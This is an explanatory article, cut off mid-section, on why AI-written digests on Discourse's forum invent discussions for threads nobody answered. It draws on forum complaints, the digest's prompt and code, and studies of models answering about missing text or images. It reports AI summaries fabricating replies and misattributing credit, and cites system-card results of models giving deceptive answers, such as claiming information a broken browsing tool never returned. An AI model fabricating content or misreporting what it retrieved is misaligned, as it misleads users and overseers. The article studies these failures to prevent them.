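# AI summaries of forum threads with few or no replies: why models invent a discussion and how to prevent it

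## What goes wrong when a model summarises a thread nobody answered?

Internet forums produce more text than most members have time to read, so some forum software now offers summaries written by a language model. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives with words likely to come next. To get a summary, the forum software sends the model a prompt (written instructions) and the posts to summarise. Together these form the context, which is all the text the model receives for one request. The model and the software around it make up the summariser.

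Some summaries cover a single thread, which is an opening post and any replies (some forum software calls this a topic). Others, known as digests, cover many threads over a period such as a day. Both kinds rest on the assumption that a thread contains an exchange to condense, but many threads don't. A member's question may get no answer, or the only reply may be "+1". When summarising such a thread, a model sometimes fabricates a discussion, writing that people replied, debated or proposed remedies. A clear public example comes from the support forum of a company that makes forum software.

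### The complaint on Discourse's own forum

Discourse runs its support forum, Meta, on its own product. By mid-January 2024, staff there were publishing AI-written digests daily at 5:00, 13:00 and 21:00 UTC, each covering the previous 24 hours. They also opened a thread for comments on the digests, *Daily Summary Feedback*. Staff and members called the bot "Bert". The opening post of the early edition, *Daily Summary (5am UTC)*, warned readers that AI "does hallucinate, it is unavoidable", and promised that staff would try to correct by hand any errors they spotted.

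Some months later, a member wrote in *Daily Summary Feedback* that the feature hallucinated "quite a few times". In the member's example, a thread had received no replies or other interaction, but the digest summarised it as "Some options were discussed but no definitive solution." The member asked whether there was a way to filter this so that a post without replies would not get an imagined summary.

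The complaint is post 172 of the feedback thread. Lilly (2024) wrote post 148 on April 1 and Moin (2024) wrote post 189 on August 23, so the complaint falls between those dates, probably around mid-year.

The line is eight words long and contains three claims.

| Words in the digest | Claim | Checked against the thread |
|---|---|---|
| "were discussed" | Members exchanged views | False: nobody replied |
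| "Some options" | More than one possible remedy came up | False, on the member's account: nobody discussed or investigated any solution |
| "no definitive solution" | The thread reached no settled answer | True, but only because nobody had tried to give one |

The judgement about "some options" depends on the complaint being accurate. If the opening post itself listed options, such as reinstalling or restoring a backup, the phrase would be partly justified, though "discussed" would still be wrong. The member's description makes this unlikely.

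Saying "but no definitive solution" about an unanswered thread is accurate but misleading, because the words "but" and "definitive" imply that people tried to help and made some progress. A reader with the same problem would conclude that the community had looked into it without solving it, when nobody had looked into it.

A correct entry would have been about as short:

> A member asked for help with [the problem in the opening post]. Nobody has replied yet.

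Some entries in the editions that Discourse published are close to this form. One says a user "was seeking confirmation" that a login plugin honours a certain parameter, and adds no answer or debate. Another starts with "A discussion about disabling user cards was initiated" and then describes one user's question, so it calls the question a discussion even though it invents no reply.

### Faithfulness, hallucination and abstention

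A summary is faithful when its source supports every claim in it. The line about options fails that standard, even though one of its three claims is true.

A summary is faithful when its source supports it, so a claim in a summary can be true but unfaithful. *Dagelijkse samenvatting Feedback*, the feedback thread under its Dutch title, contains an example from early 2024. A member complained that Bert was "still making stuff up" and crediting them with things they had not done. They later added that they had since posted in the thread concerned, because the digest had led them to it. The digest's claim had become true, but it was still unfaithful because no post supported it when the model wrote it.

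Content that a model generates without support is usually called a hallucination. The hallucination is intrinsic if it contradicts the source. In the feedback thread on January 4, 2026, Heliosurge (2026) gave the example of a plugin they had posted, which the digest described as a theme component, a different kind of add-on. Readers can see the conflict by comparing the digest with the original post.

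"Some options were discussed" is an extrinsic hallucination, meaning content that the source neither states nor implies, because the opening post didn't mention a discussion. It would be an intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the source, if the model's input stated that the thread had no replies. In a request to the model from March 2024, which staff pasted into *Daily Summary Feedback*, every post has a number but no line gives a thread's reply count. If the software had added "replies: 0", the same summary would have contradicted its source. This difference affects checking, because a checker can find a contradiction by comparing two statements, but with an unanswered thread there may be only the summary's statement to look at.

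Abstention means declining to summarise, or saying that the material is missing. The summariser could have left the unanswered thread out of the digest, or it could have reported the question and added that nobody had replied. The corrected entry above does the second, so it abstains only on the missing discussion. Leaving the thread out would also have been faithful, but it would have omitted the one useful fact available, that somebody was still waiting for help.

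### The replies

The digest's maintainer took the complaint as a request to stop Bert hallucinating and replied, "that is not something I can consistently do," but expected accuracy to rise as the underlying tools improved. Another reply described a plan to build that part of the digest from separate summaries of each thread. According to that reply, this could remove a number of problems, but more reliability would require rounds of validation and could get very costly.

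None of this took up the filter. The conversation moved on to category names that the bot had misspelt.

The maintainer answered a broader question than the member had asked. "Not consistently" was a fair answer in 2024 to the hard question of whether a model can stop hallucinating in general, but the software could have checked the forum's own database for replies before calling the model. The existing design was what Discourse called a "1 shot report", in which the model wrote the whole digest in one go. Summarising each thread separately would have given the software an obvious point at which to skip unanswered threads. It would not have solved the problem by itself, because a model given a single unanswered post still has no discussion to condense.

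That left correction by hand, which was already proving difficult. In spring 2024, someone posting in *Daily Summary Feedback* invited people to edit out any hallucinations they found. Someone replied that most people didn't have permission to edit the digests, and that their own editing had become much harder now that the digests were in HTML, the markup language of web pages. The person who had invited the edits admitted to being "not sure what we can do here" about hallucinations in general.

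Discourse kept changing the digest's model, so the maintainer's hope about better tools can be loosely compared with what came afterwards. Early in 2024, before the complaint, Discourse had replaced OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. After the complaint it switched to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which staff thought somewhat better. By January 2026 the digest used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and later that year, according to a staff post in *Daily Summary Feedback*, it switched to a copy of DeepSeek V4 Flash on Discourse's own machines.

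On or shortly before October 11, 2024, a member complained in *Daily Summary Feedback* that the digest had credited them with something they had not done, during a week they had taken off. A follow-up pointed out that "no one even responded to that topic", so the bot could not simply have put the wrong name on somebody else's reply. In the next post, Lilly (2024) joked that Bert "keeps fibbing to overstate my activity". On November 12, 2025, ToddZ (2025) wrote, "Er… there have been no replies to that topic yet", apparently about the same kind of mistake.

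So the error still occurred about sixteen months after the maintainer's reply, despite the change of models. Two later complaints don't show whether it had become much rarer.

### Other errors in the same digest

Most complaints in the feedback thread are about other problems, which are worth distinguishing because members tend to call them all hallucinations.

Many of the errors involve credit. Overgrow (2024) wrote on September 11, 2024, "I haven't participated in that topic." In the early 2024 posts of *Dagelijkse samenvatting Feedback*, the digest confused two staff members with similar names and credited someone with being instrumental in a colleague's fix. Some entries had the wrong date or link, and the digest presented one "insight" from 2021 as news. Elsewhere, the digest misdescribed the purpose of a post. ondrej (2024) objected that "no feature request was made", since ondrej had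 only linked to an existing one.

The complaints from January 2026 are similarly mixed. In *毎日の概要フィードバック*, the thread's Japanese version, one member reported that the digest had several times credited them with things they had neither said nor done, and attributed this to how language models work. A staff member found that Gemini 3 Flash was inventing random tags and planned to revise the prompt. Another reader was startled to appear in the digest because of a thread they might, at most, have opened. A few days earlier, the same reader had been delighted with the digest and had at first briefly thought a person had written it. On January 25, ToddZ (2026) complained that an entry greatly exaggerated their contribution to a thread.

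ToddZ's complaint about an exaggerated role is harder to check than a claim of discussion in an unanswered thread. ToddZ had contributed to the thread, so somebody would have to read the posts and judge how large the contribution was, and reasonable readers might differ. When a thread has no replies, the reply count is enough to show that "Some options were discussed" is false. A filter on the number of replies would therefore catch the fabricated discussion, but not ToddZ's exaggerated role, Heliosurge's mislabelled plugin or the invented tags.

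The exchange from the autumn of 2024 is a borderline case because a named person was credited with a reply that didn't exist. A thread with a single "+1" that the digest presented as a debate would be another. It has one reply, which again raises the question of how much exchange amounts to a discussion.

These are all user reports, and they give no error rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many unanswered threads the digests covered and how many of those entries contained invented replies, but nobody in the feedback thread counted either. The volume was considerable, as the instructions in the March 2024 request allowed up to 25 threads in the main list of each digest and there were three digests a day, though they overlapped a lot.

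The complaints also probably over-represent errors that name a member, because people notice their own names and, in the digest's first weeks, a mention also sent the member a notification. A line such as "some options were discussed" names nobody, so a reader can catch it only by opening the thread or remembering that it had no replies. Invented discussions could therefore be more common than their share of the complaints suggests, although the complaints don't establish that they are.

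The closest thing to measurement was informal. After the change from GPT-4 Turbo to Claude 3 Opus in early 2024, a post in *Dagelijkse samenvatting Feedback* asked readers whether they had noticed less hallucination. Almost two years later, while complaining about the exaggerated entry, ToddZ asked whether it would help anyone to keep a record of especially wrong AI summaries, and the next post was a joke about the bot not following orders.

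## What does the summariser actually see?

Discourse offers summaries of single threads as well as digests. To summarise a thread, a reader opens it and presses a button. Discourse recommends this feature for "mega topics and large discussions", stores the summaries so that other readers get the same text, and warns that they may be inaccurate. But a moderator of OpenAI's forum, which runs on Discourse, reported seeing the button on a thread with a single reply and on a private message with no reply. Still, the reader has the thread open and can see whether anyone has answered.

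To make a digest, the software gathers the posts that members wrote in a set period, such as the last 24 hours, and sends them all to the model in one request. Nobody chooses the threads by hand, so a thread with one post can be included alongside a thread with forty. The code that selects the posts and writes them into the request determines what information the model gets about each thread, and an early version of that code is public.

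### How the prototype selects posts

SamSaffron (2023), the most frequent contributor to Discourse's AI code, published a prototype on December 14, 2023. It builds the context in five steps.

1. It finds every ordinary post from the chosen period. It skips private messages, hidden posts, deleted threads and, unless an administrator allows them, categories that only some members can read.
2. It sorts the posts by likes, with the most liked first. Among posts with equal likes, the newest comes first.
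3. It keeps posts from the top of that order until it reaches a cap. The default is 100, though SamSaffron's own test run, which covered seven days, used 200. Posts by a priority group, such as staff, can take their places first.
4. It cuts each post to about 600 characters and labels the shortened ones as excerpts.
5. It groups the remaining posts by thread and prints a header above each group, with the thread's title, ID number, category, likes, tags and creation date.

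The header doesn't include the number of replies. The code was already reading the thread's like total from the forum's database, so adding a reply count would have taken about one more line of code.

Two other numbers can indirectly show the model that posts are missing. At the top of the context, the prototype prints the number of new posts in the period, counted before it applies the cap. A model that received 200 posts under a total of 500 could work out that 300 were missing, but not which threads they came from. The other number is the like total in the header. If a thread has nine likes and the only post shown has two, other posts must have received the rest. The like total can't reveal missing replies that nobody liked.

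### What has changed since

The request from March 2024 that staff pasted into *Daily Summary Feedback* has a slightly different format. Headers now include "solved: true" if the thread has an accepted answer, and a line of three dots marks where earlier posts are missing. Some excerpts are longer than a thousand characters. The headers no longer include the like total, so the clue it gave is missing too, and they still don't include a reply count.

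This request covers the 24 hours up to about 21:00 UTC on March 14. It gives totals of 159 new posts and 22 new threads. The posts printed below also number 159, so the cap dropped none that day. These posts belong to 57 threads, old and new.

Seven of the 22 new threads, almost a third, consist of an opening post alone, so they gave the model no exchange to summarise. One is a staff announcement and another is a blog article, but the other five are questions, requests and problem reports from members, including "Weighted user search" and "Add tags based on user selection". This is only one day on one forum, but staff posted the request to explain why a digest had broken off early, not to illustrate unanswered threads.

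Discourse has since moved its AI code into its main repository and archived the separate one, as Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* records. Discourse's current guide gives defaults close to the prototype's, with 100 posts per digest and 150 tokens, or roughly 600 characters of English, per post. Administrators can now exclude categories and tags, or have the digest cover a period that ended some days ago. The guide lists no setting for a minimum number of replies. The model still writes the report in a single pass, rather than building it from separate thread summaries as planned.

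One of the new settings, a debug mode, adds the model's raw input and output to the digest as a follow-up post, so administrators investigating an invented discussion can check exactly what their forum sent the model.

### One unanswered post in the context

Suppose a member asks for help with broken images and nobody answers. In the March 2024 format, this invented thread would reach the model as follows:

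```
### Images broken after restoring a backup
topic_id: 300412
category: support
tags: backup
2024-03-14 09:12

post_number: 1
2024-03-14 09:12
user: example_user
likes: 0
I restored last night's backup on a new server. The text is fine,
but every uploaded image shows as a broken link. How do I get the
images back?
```

The next line would be the title of another thread. No marker shows that the first thread has ended or that the post is still unanswered.

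The block shows only that a member restored a backup, the images broke, and the member wants them back. It doesn't mention any options, replies or attempts at a fix, but it doesn't rule them out, so a summariser could still add a line such as "Some options were discussed."

The block looks like an exception among the surrounding threads. In the real March request, 35 of the 57 threads had at least two posts in the context, and many followed a pattern of question, answer and thanks.

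### Three situations that look the same

The model would receive exactly the same block in at least three situations.

| What happened | Posts the model receives | Is "nobody has replied" true? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever replied | Post 1 | Yes |
| Members replied after the period ended | Post 1 | Only until the first reply |
| Members replied during the period, but the cap dropped their replies | Post 1 | No |

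Replies probably often arrive after the period closes. All five of the members' unanswered threads in the March request were posted at 16:39 or later, so the oldest was less than four and a half hours old when the period closed. They were too new to count as neglected, and some may have been answered by the time anyone read the digest. If the digest covers an earlier period, those answers may already be in the database when the software runs, but the date limit keeps them out of the context.

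The cap is most likely to hide replies when members like a question but not its answer. The March request contains two such threads, "SEO Problems" and a question about bypassing the forum's checks on new posts. In each, the opening post had one like and the only reply had none. Both replies reached the model because the cap dropped nothing that day. With a cap of 90, the prototype's sorting rule (leaving aside any priority group) would have kept the 87 posts with likes and the three newest posts without likes. It would have dropped both replies, so both threads would have looked unanswered.

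With the default cap of 100, the two replies would have stayed in the context because they were fairly recent, but two of the five unanswered threads would have dropped out because their opening posts had no likes. A tight cap can therefore make answered threads look unanswered and remove some unanswered threads entirely.

The three dots don't resolve this. In the March request they appear wherever the post numbers jump, for example when the first post shown is number 6. If the missing posts come at the end of a thread, no later number shows the gap. A gap also doesn't always mean that the cap or the date limit removed something. One thread jumps from post 8 to post 11, although both fall within the period and the cap dropped nothing. Posts 9 and 10 had presumably been deleted or were not ordinary posts.

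This affects what counts as a faithful summary. For the thread in the original complaint, "Nobody has replied yet" would have been true, but a model with only this context would have been guessing. It could faithfully report only the question unless the software also gave it a reply count.

Even a post count might not stop the model from inventing posts. The March request lists post counts for the ten most-liked members, but later in *Daily Summary Feedback* a member objected to a digest that credited them with seven posts they had not made. That member may not have been on that day's list, so the complaint doesn't prove that the model ignored a count it had.

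Older threads have the opposite problem, because the model receives replies without the opening post. This happened in 35 of the 57 threads in March, and 15 of those had just one post in the context. For a thread about saving drafts of form templates, that post was "+1 to this feature request!" The model had to work out the request from the title and could not tell whether earlier posts contained a long debate or a single sentence.

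A daily digest for contributors to AI work on Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, separates background from news. In The DropTimes' *Nick Opris Develops Daily Digest for Drupal AI Initiative Activity*, Opris describes giving the model each issue's description so it knows what the issue is about, and explicitly telling it not to report the description as news. The news comes from issues, comments and proposed code changes updated during the period. Discourse's context doesn't separate the two, so a model has to judge which text is background and which is news.

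### Instructions that expect a reply

The request also contains instructions. Discourse published those used on Meta when it announced the feature. Staff asked the model for "20 or so interesting topics raised and discussed in the past day" and for links to at least 40 threads. They also gave it an example sentence in which one user discovers an issue and another suggests something.

An unanswered thread only partly fits this description, because a member has raised something but nobody has discussed it. Read strictly, the instruction excludes the thread, but a looser reading describes everything in the context as discussed. The request for 40 links favours the looser reading, because on a day with 40 or fewer active threads the model could not reach the target without including all of them.

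The example sentence presupposes a reply more directly, because it has a place for a second user and an unanswered thread has no second user. The model can shorten the sentence, skip the thread or invent a reply. The instructions don't show what a shortened sentence or a skipped thread should look like.

Staff probably included the example to control the layout. In January 2024, a post in *Daily Summary Feedback* complained of a "giant mush of text" and recommended giving the model an example of the row it should generate. But the example also shows the model what an entry should contain, and its sample entry includes an answer.

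By March 2024, staff had lowered the target to at least 25 links in the whole digest, but they kept "raised and discussed" and the two-user example. A separate set of instructions described the bot as a specialist in "raw internet forum conversation" that "must never produce denials". The request also began the model's answer with "Here is the report I generated for you" and left the model to continue. All this was presumably meant to stop the model from refusing or chatting, but none of it encouraged the model to point out that something was missing.

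The prototype included the rule "Only include verified information with no embellishments." Neither the published instructions nor the March request contains it. Both still require the model to back its statements with links, but this is a weaker safeguard here, because a false sentence can link to an unanswered thread and still satisfy the rule. The accuracy rule discourages unsupported claims, but it's hard to say whether it would have prevented the error, because the model still had no reply count to check against.

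We can only infer that these instructions led to the line about options. The published sample report gives this some support, as six of its ten main entries contain a form of the word "discuss". However, it links to only 11 different threads, far short of the target of 40, so the target didn't make the model pad the list, at least on that day.

Later digests are no more conclusive. In one edition of Discourse's digest from early 2026, 11 of the 15 main entries name at least two members, usually one who asks and another who answers. An entry in Discourse's *Resumo Diário (5h UTC)* from June 2026 also follows a request, for a homepage banner, with a suggested component. The model could be imitating the example, but threads with real answers would produce the same pattern. Three entries in the early 2026 edition mention only the person who raised the matter, so a model can depart from the two-user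 form.

The reported line isn't a close copy of the example either, since it contains no names or specific proposals. Staff may also have changed the instructions between March 2024 and the complaint. Random variation in the model's wording is a less likely explanation, because the temperature setting, which controls it, was 0 in the prototype and 0.2 in the March request. At such low values, a model chooses its most probable words nearly every time.

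A direct test would give one model the same posts twice, once with the original instructions and once with "discussed" and the second user removed, and count the invented replies in the summaries of single-post threads. Nobody has published such a test for forum digests, so the nearest evidence comes from experiments on required fields in other tasks.

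## How often do models summarise material that is not there?

Nobody seems to have published a count of invented discussions in summaries of unanswered forum threads. Counting them would not be hard. Someone could compare digest entries about single-post threads with the threads themselves. If 300 entries contained no invented reply, the true rate would very likely be below 1%. The request from March 2024 had seven new threads with only an opening post. At that pace, Discourse's forum would produce 300 in about six weeks, although the digest wouldn't mention them all.

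The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers leave something out of a model's input, ask about it anyway, and count how often the model answers as if it were there. The most relevant experiment tested text summaries, but it used old models. Most tests of newer models use pictures.

### A topic that none of the documents mention

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, studied the errors models make when summarising several documents at once. They used two collections that Laban and colleagues had generated with GPT-4o for an earlier benchmark. One has 500 news articles on five subjects, such as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. The other has 500 conversations between two to four people in five settings, such as a doctor's appointment. The documents average about 750 words. Laban's team had built each one around a list of planned facts, so Belem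 and colleagues knew which subtopics a document covered and which it left out.

To test how models handle missing topics, they modified 250 samples from these collections by pairing each set of documents with a subtopic that fitted the general theme but none of the documents discussed. An invented example is a set of articles about Foot Locker's sales, paired with a request for everything they contain about staff training.

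The model had to list all the facts on the subtopic in bullet points. If it found nothing relevant, it had to write only "No insights found". The prompt included this second instruction twice, and a reliable model would have followed it every time.

All five models often summarised topics that were missing from the source text. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so up to 79.35% of the time, with its worst result on conversations, and GPT-4o did so up to 44% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B did best. It abstained in about 71% of the news samples, so it still summarised a missing topic in more than a quarter of them.

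Models also abstained less often as the number of documents rose from two to ten, especially with conversations. Belem and colleagues didn't test why, but their description of the data suggests a reason. In the news collection they sampled from, a pair of articles contained about 11 facts on three subtopics, while a set of ten contained about 35 facts on seven subtopics. All of these facts shared a general theme with the missing subtopic, so a longer input gave the model more material it could mistake for an answer. With conversations, the number of facts roughly quadrupled, from 5 to 22, which fits the steeper fall in abstention.

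A similar pattern could arise simply because a model has to reject every document as irrelevant to abstain correctly. If it wrongly accepted each document with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, it would abstain on 90% of pairs but only 60% of sets of ten. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that abstained on 75% of pairs would then abstain on only 24% of sets of ten, whereas Llama's rate fell by less than 8%. The models also probably didn't lose track of the instruction in a long input, because the prompt put it after the documents.

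If near matches are the cause, an unanswered post sent to the model by itself should be one of the easier cases, because it contains little that resembles a discussion. A digest is much harder. In the March 2024 request, the unanswered posts were mixed in with some 50 other threads full of suggestions, fixes and thanks, all from the same forum and often about the same features.

The digest's instructions also differed from those in the experiment. Belem and colleagues gave their models an approved way to report that nothing was there, which the models often didn't use. Discourse's request included no such option and prohibited the bot from ever producing denials. But the right output in the experiment was no summary at all, while an unanswered thread still contains a question to report. A model that can write a true sentence about the question may be less likely to invent a discussion. The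 experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters more, so its percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for forums.

### What the models wrote instead

A model that fails to abstain hasn't necessarily made anything up. Belem and colleagues counted only whether the model wrote a summary, which could have consisted of true facts about a neighbouring subtopic.

Their manual review suggests that this is common. They read more than 700 bullet points from over 150 summaries by the same five models and sorted the faulty ones into four types. A bullet point could belong to more than one type, so each model's percentages add up to more than 100. The results for news articles were as follows.

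| Model | Faulty bullet points | Generic or padded | Broke the instructions | Distorted a detail | Unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31 | 52% | 39% | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 55 | 62% | 53% | 22% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47 | 79% | 23% | 11% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 | 60% | 72% | 16% | 4% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 60 | 53% | 87% | 36% | 3% |

Outright fabrication, shown in the last column, was rare. Most faulty points were true but either useless or off topic. However, the review covered only pairs of documents that contained the requested topic, and the models may have invented more when it was missing.

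This limits how far the 79% figure applies to forums. A model asked about a missing subtopic can fill its list with real facts from the same articles, but an unanswered thread contains no other discussion to report. A model that likewise always produced something would have to restate the question, borrow from another thread or invent an exchange.

Two patterns described in the review more closely resemble the line in Discourse's digest. The researchers counted summaries that turn one person's opinion into a general claim as distorting details. "Some options were discussed" would be a similar distortion if the opening post had mentioned options. GPT-4o and Gemini also tended to end with one or two points that emphasised a lesson, and "no definitive solution" has the same concluding tone.

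In another version of the experiment, perhaps more relevant here than the one with missing topics, Belem and colleagues asked the models to report only facts that appeared in at least two documents. The share of faulty bullet points was higher than with the ordinary request, by about 10 percentage points for news and 4 for conversations. When the researchers reviewed the news summaries, they found that 59% to 67% of all faulty points presented facts as shared when they were not. A digest makes much the same mistake when it reports one member's question as a discussion. A single post should be easier to recognise than a fact that appears in only one of several long articles, but the experiment shows that models could fail to follow a plain instruction to look for a second source.

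The paper's best-known figure is that up to 75% of a summary's content was hallucinated. That figure counts every bullet point that matched none of the planned facts, including generic remarks that were true, so it is not a rate of false statements. It comes from conversations in which the requested topic was present. The equivalent maximum for news was 45%, and this gap is a reason for concern because forum threads resemble conversations more than news articles. Results for conversations also depended heavily on the grading, as treating partial matches as wrong instead of right could change them by about 30 percentage points.

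The researchers also noticed padding when they drafted the prompt. An early version limited summaries to 300 words. When there was little to report, models still wrote up to 200 words more than the relevant facts needed, apparently because they treated the limit as a target. Asking for a "concise and clear" summary instead made the summaries 50 to 150 words shorter. Requiring a fixed number of entries in a digest could also cause padding on a quiet day.

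### Newer models and missing text

The developers have since replaced all five models, and nobody seems to have repeated the missing-topic test on their successors. More recent tests of missing text use tasks other than summarisation.

The closest evidence is in the system card, the developer's published report on safety tests, for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic described in April 2026. Anthropic tested for what it calls input hallucinations, in which the model misrepresents its own context. One set of 500 prompts referred to missing attachments or contained unfilled placeholders. Another 500 called for tools the model didn't have. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the card, reports that the model avoided such errors 84.8% of the time on one of these two sets.

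Forum software builds its requests from templates, so a summariser could realistically receive a prompt with an unfilled placeholder where the replies should be. The model would then face almost the same situation as in Anthropic's test. An ordinary unanswered thread is less conspicuous because a forum post with no replies is a complete piece of text, whereas a prompt that mentions an attached report is obviously incomplete without the report.

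The remaining 15% or so would be noticeable in a busy digest. If that failure rate applied to the seven single-post threads in the March request, and the digest covered them all, readers would see about one invented discussion a day. This is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that the rate applies to such threads.

OpenAI has run a different test, in which a model must answer a question by browsing the web but every call to the browsing tool returns an error. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the older model o3 gave a deceptive response 61% of the time, for example by presenting information it had never retrieved, compared with 11% for GPT-5. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) gives rates of about 9% for both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

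The improvement came partly from deliberate training. OpenAI had given GPT-5 tasks it couldn't complete, including some with disabled tools or missing input, and rewarded it for admitting the problem. The test resembled this training, so GPT-5 could well do worse when something less familiar is missing, such as the replies to a thread.

The broken browser also differs from an unanswered thread in that it produces an error message showing that something has failed. Discourse's request gave no equivalent sign, because its headers had no reply count. But o3 received error messages too and still misled the user in most cases, so an explicit sign helps only if the model takes it into account.

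Results are less encouraging on questions with no proper answer. OpenAI also ran AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues' collection of questions that are unanswerable, badly posed or missing necessary details. GPT-5 identified 53% of the questions on which it should have abstained, compared with 44% for o3. The questions vary widely, and few resemble a request for a summary, but the results show that a model can become much better at reporting a broken tool while improving only modestly at identifying questions that can't be answered.

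### Pictures that nobody attached

Researchers have tested models with missing images far more often than with missing text, probably because the test is easy to set up. They take a question about an image and send it to the model without the image. The correct response is to ask for the image.

OpenAI tested its models on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, without showing them the charts. Its launch page, *Introducing GPT-5*, reports that o3 confidently answered the questions 86.7% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. The next two versions did worse than GPT-5.

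| Model | Test | Answered without the picture | Deceptive with a broken browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | August 2025 | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 9% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | December 2025 | 34% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2, flexible answer format | December 2025 | 54% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2, strict answer format | December 2025 | 89% | 9% |

(The browser test had no separate formats, so GPT-5.2's single result appears in both rows.)

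The August and December figures may not be fully comparable, since the later report separates the questions by answer format and the earlier one doesn't. The comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is safer because both took the same test in December. OpenAI attributed part of the increase to prompts with strict requirements, such as "Only output an integer". These prompts don't allow an explanation that the picture is missing, and GPT-5.2 prioritised the required format. But the format made almost no difference to GPT-5.1, which failed about 34% of the time either way, and GPT-5.2 failed in more than half of the cases even with a flexible format.

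Two lessons apply fairly well to forums. A forum that switches to a newer model can't assume the new model will abstain more often. This is consistent with Discourse's experience of similar complaints under several models. A fixed digest layout may also lead some models to fill it in whatever the thread contains. The size of the effect doesn't carry over, because a digest entry is free text, so a model can write "nobody has replied".

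The most detailed study of how models respond to missing pictures is *Mirage*, by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026). They define a mirage as an answer that describes, without any sign of doubt, a picture the model never received. They distinguish this from an ordinary hallucination, in which the model adds a wrong detail to something that exists. In a mirage the model gets the whole situation wrong, and the rest of its answer may be consistent with that mistake. By this definition, an invented discussion in an unanswered thread is closer to a mirage than to an ordinary hallucination such as a misattributed reply.

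Researchers asked leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 200 questions about pictures without supplying the pictures. The questions covered 20 categories, from chest X-rays to car number plates. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer mentioned the missing picture or expressed uncertainty. If it did neither, the answer counted as a mirage. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time.

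The answers were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate, "BYR 3342", and a count of exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on the same non-existent microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Discourse's "some options" is vaguer, which may make it harder to catch because it gives no name or number that a reader could look up.

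Asadi and colleagues then added an instruction that often appears in tests of such models: "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." With this instruction, most of the models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. A line stating that the message had one attachment also raised the rate dramatically. Both additions implied that a picture existed, and the models responded as if it did. Discourse's request for topics "raised and discussed" similarly implies that a discussion took place. Rules such as the prototype's "Only include verified information" may not prevent the problem, because an instruction to rely on the evidence doesn't tell the model that there is none.

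The same models responded that a picture was missing more often in their public chat apps than through an API, the interface that other software uses. Forum software normally uses an API, so an administrator who tests a one-post thread in a chat window may get a more careful answer than the forum's own summariser would give.

The mirage rates probably overstate the risk for a one-post thread that the software sends by itself. A question such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" makes no sense without the picture, so the model must either object or invent something. With an unanswered thread, it can instead describe the question and stop. It also has the text of the post, which shows that only one person has written. The rates are more relevant when the instructions require an outcome or a range of views.

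*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) later extended the test to newer models and to questions that come with a useless picture. It tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, on four versions of each question: one with the right picture, one with a wrong picture from the same field, one with a wrong picture from another field, and one with a black rectangle. A model should answer only the version with the right picture.

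Miah and colleagues define the mirage rate as the number of wrongly answered questions divided by all questions, including those with the right picture. Three quarters of the questions had no usable picture, so a model that always answered would score 75%. The 14 models scored between 57.3% and 75.0%. To find the share of unusable pictures that a model accepted, one multiplies its score by 4/3:

```
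57.3% × 4/3 = about 76%
75.0% × 4/3 = 100%
```

With an ordinary prompt, even the most careful of the 14 models answered about three quarters of the questions it should have declined. When the prompt told the models to classify the picture before answering, the more capable ones partly corrected themselves, but the weaker ones still accepted most pictures.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, an October 2026 study, describes a training recipe that reduced mirages on invalid pictures from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18% across ten models. The recipe eliminated mirages for blank images, but the trained models sometimes refused to answer when the picture was fine. The remaining mirages came mainly from wrong pictures in the right field. An X-ray of another patient looks like suitable evidence, much as a reply in a neighbouring thread about backups looks to a summariser like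 part of a discussion about backups.

If the same pattern holds for text, training could make a model reliable on a post given to it alone before it becomes reliable on an unanswered post in a digest of many threads. But a forum that only buys access to a finished model can't do this training itself, and a summariser that wrongly declined to summarise threads would leave out real discussions.

### When part of the material is present

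An unanswered thread and a thread whose replies the software left out can give the model identical input, as they could in Discourse's digest. Removing the whole picture is a poor test of how a model handles missing replies, because in that case the model has some evidence and needs to allow for the possibility that there is more.

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested this with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In one task, a model had to name a film's genres from either its plot summary or its poster, predict what it would answer if it had both, and decide whether the evidence it had was sufficient. The researchers then supplied both and compared the new answer with the prediction.

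For the typical model, the added material changed the answer for 70.1% of the films. On the other three tasks, which involved mathematical functions, networks and driving scenes, it changed between 7.4% and 34.4% of answers. The models predicted few of these changes, with a typical predicted rate of no more than 9.6% on any task. They rarely called the evidence insufficient, though they were often right when they did.

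Some of this confidence came from the prompt, which told the models that repeating their current answer was normal if the missing material would add nothing. When the researchers removed that remark for two of the models, the rate at which they predicted their answers would change for films rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. The new rate was still far too low in most of the settings tested.

The comparison with a forum is loose, since the researchers asked for film genres, not a summary, and a changed answer isn't necessarily a better one. It also applies only when replies exist. If a post has no replies, a model is right to consider it the complete thread. But a model that judges by the post alone will probably reach the same conclusion when the software has dropped the replies. Giving the model the number of replies is therefore better than asking it whether it has seen the whole thread.

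## Why does a model invent a discussion instead of reporting none?

A model given a single unanswered post could report that nobody has replied, or just describe the question, but models often do neither. Researchers have suggested three kinds of explanation. The requested output may have no place to report a lack of replies, models may be bad at detecting that something is missing, or training may have rewarded confident guesses over admissions of ignorance. None of the experiments behind these explanations used unanswered forum threads, though one tested something similar.

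### A form that requires an answer

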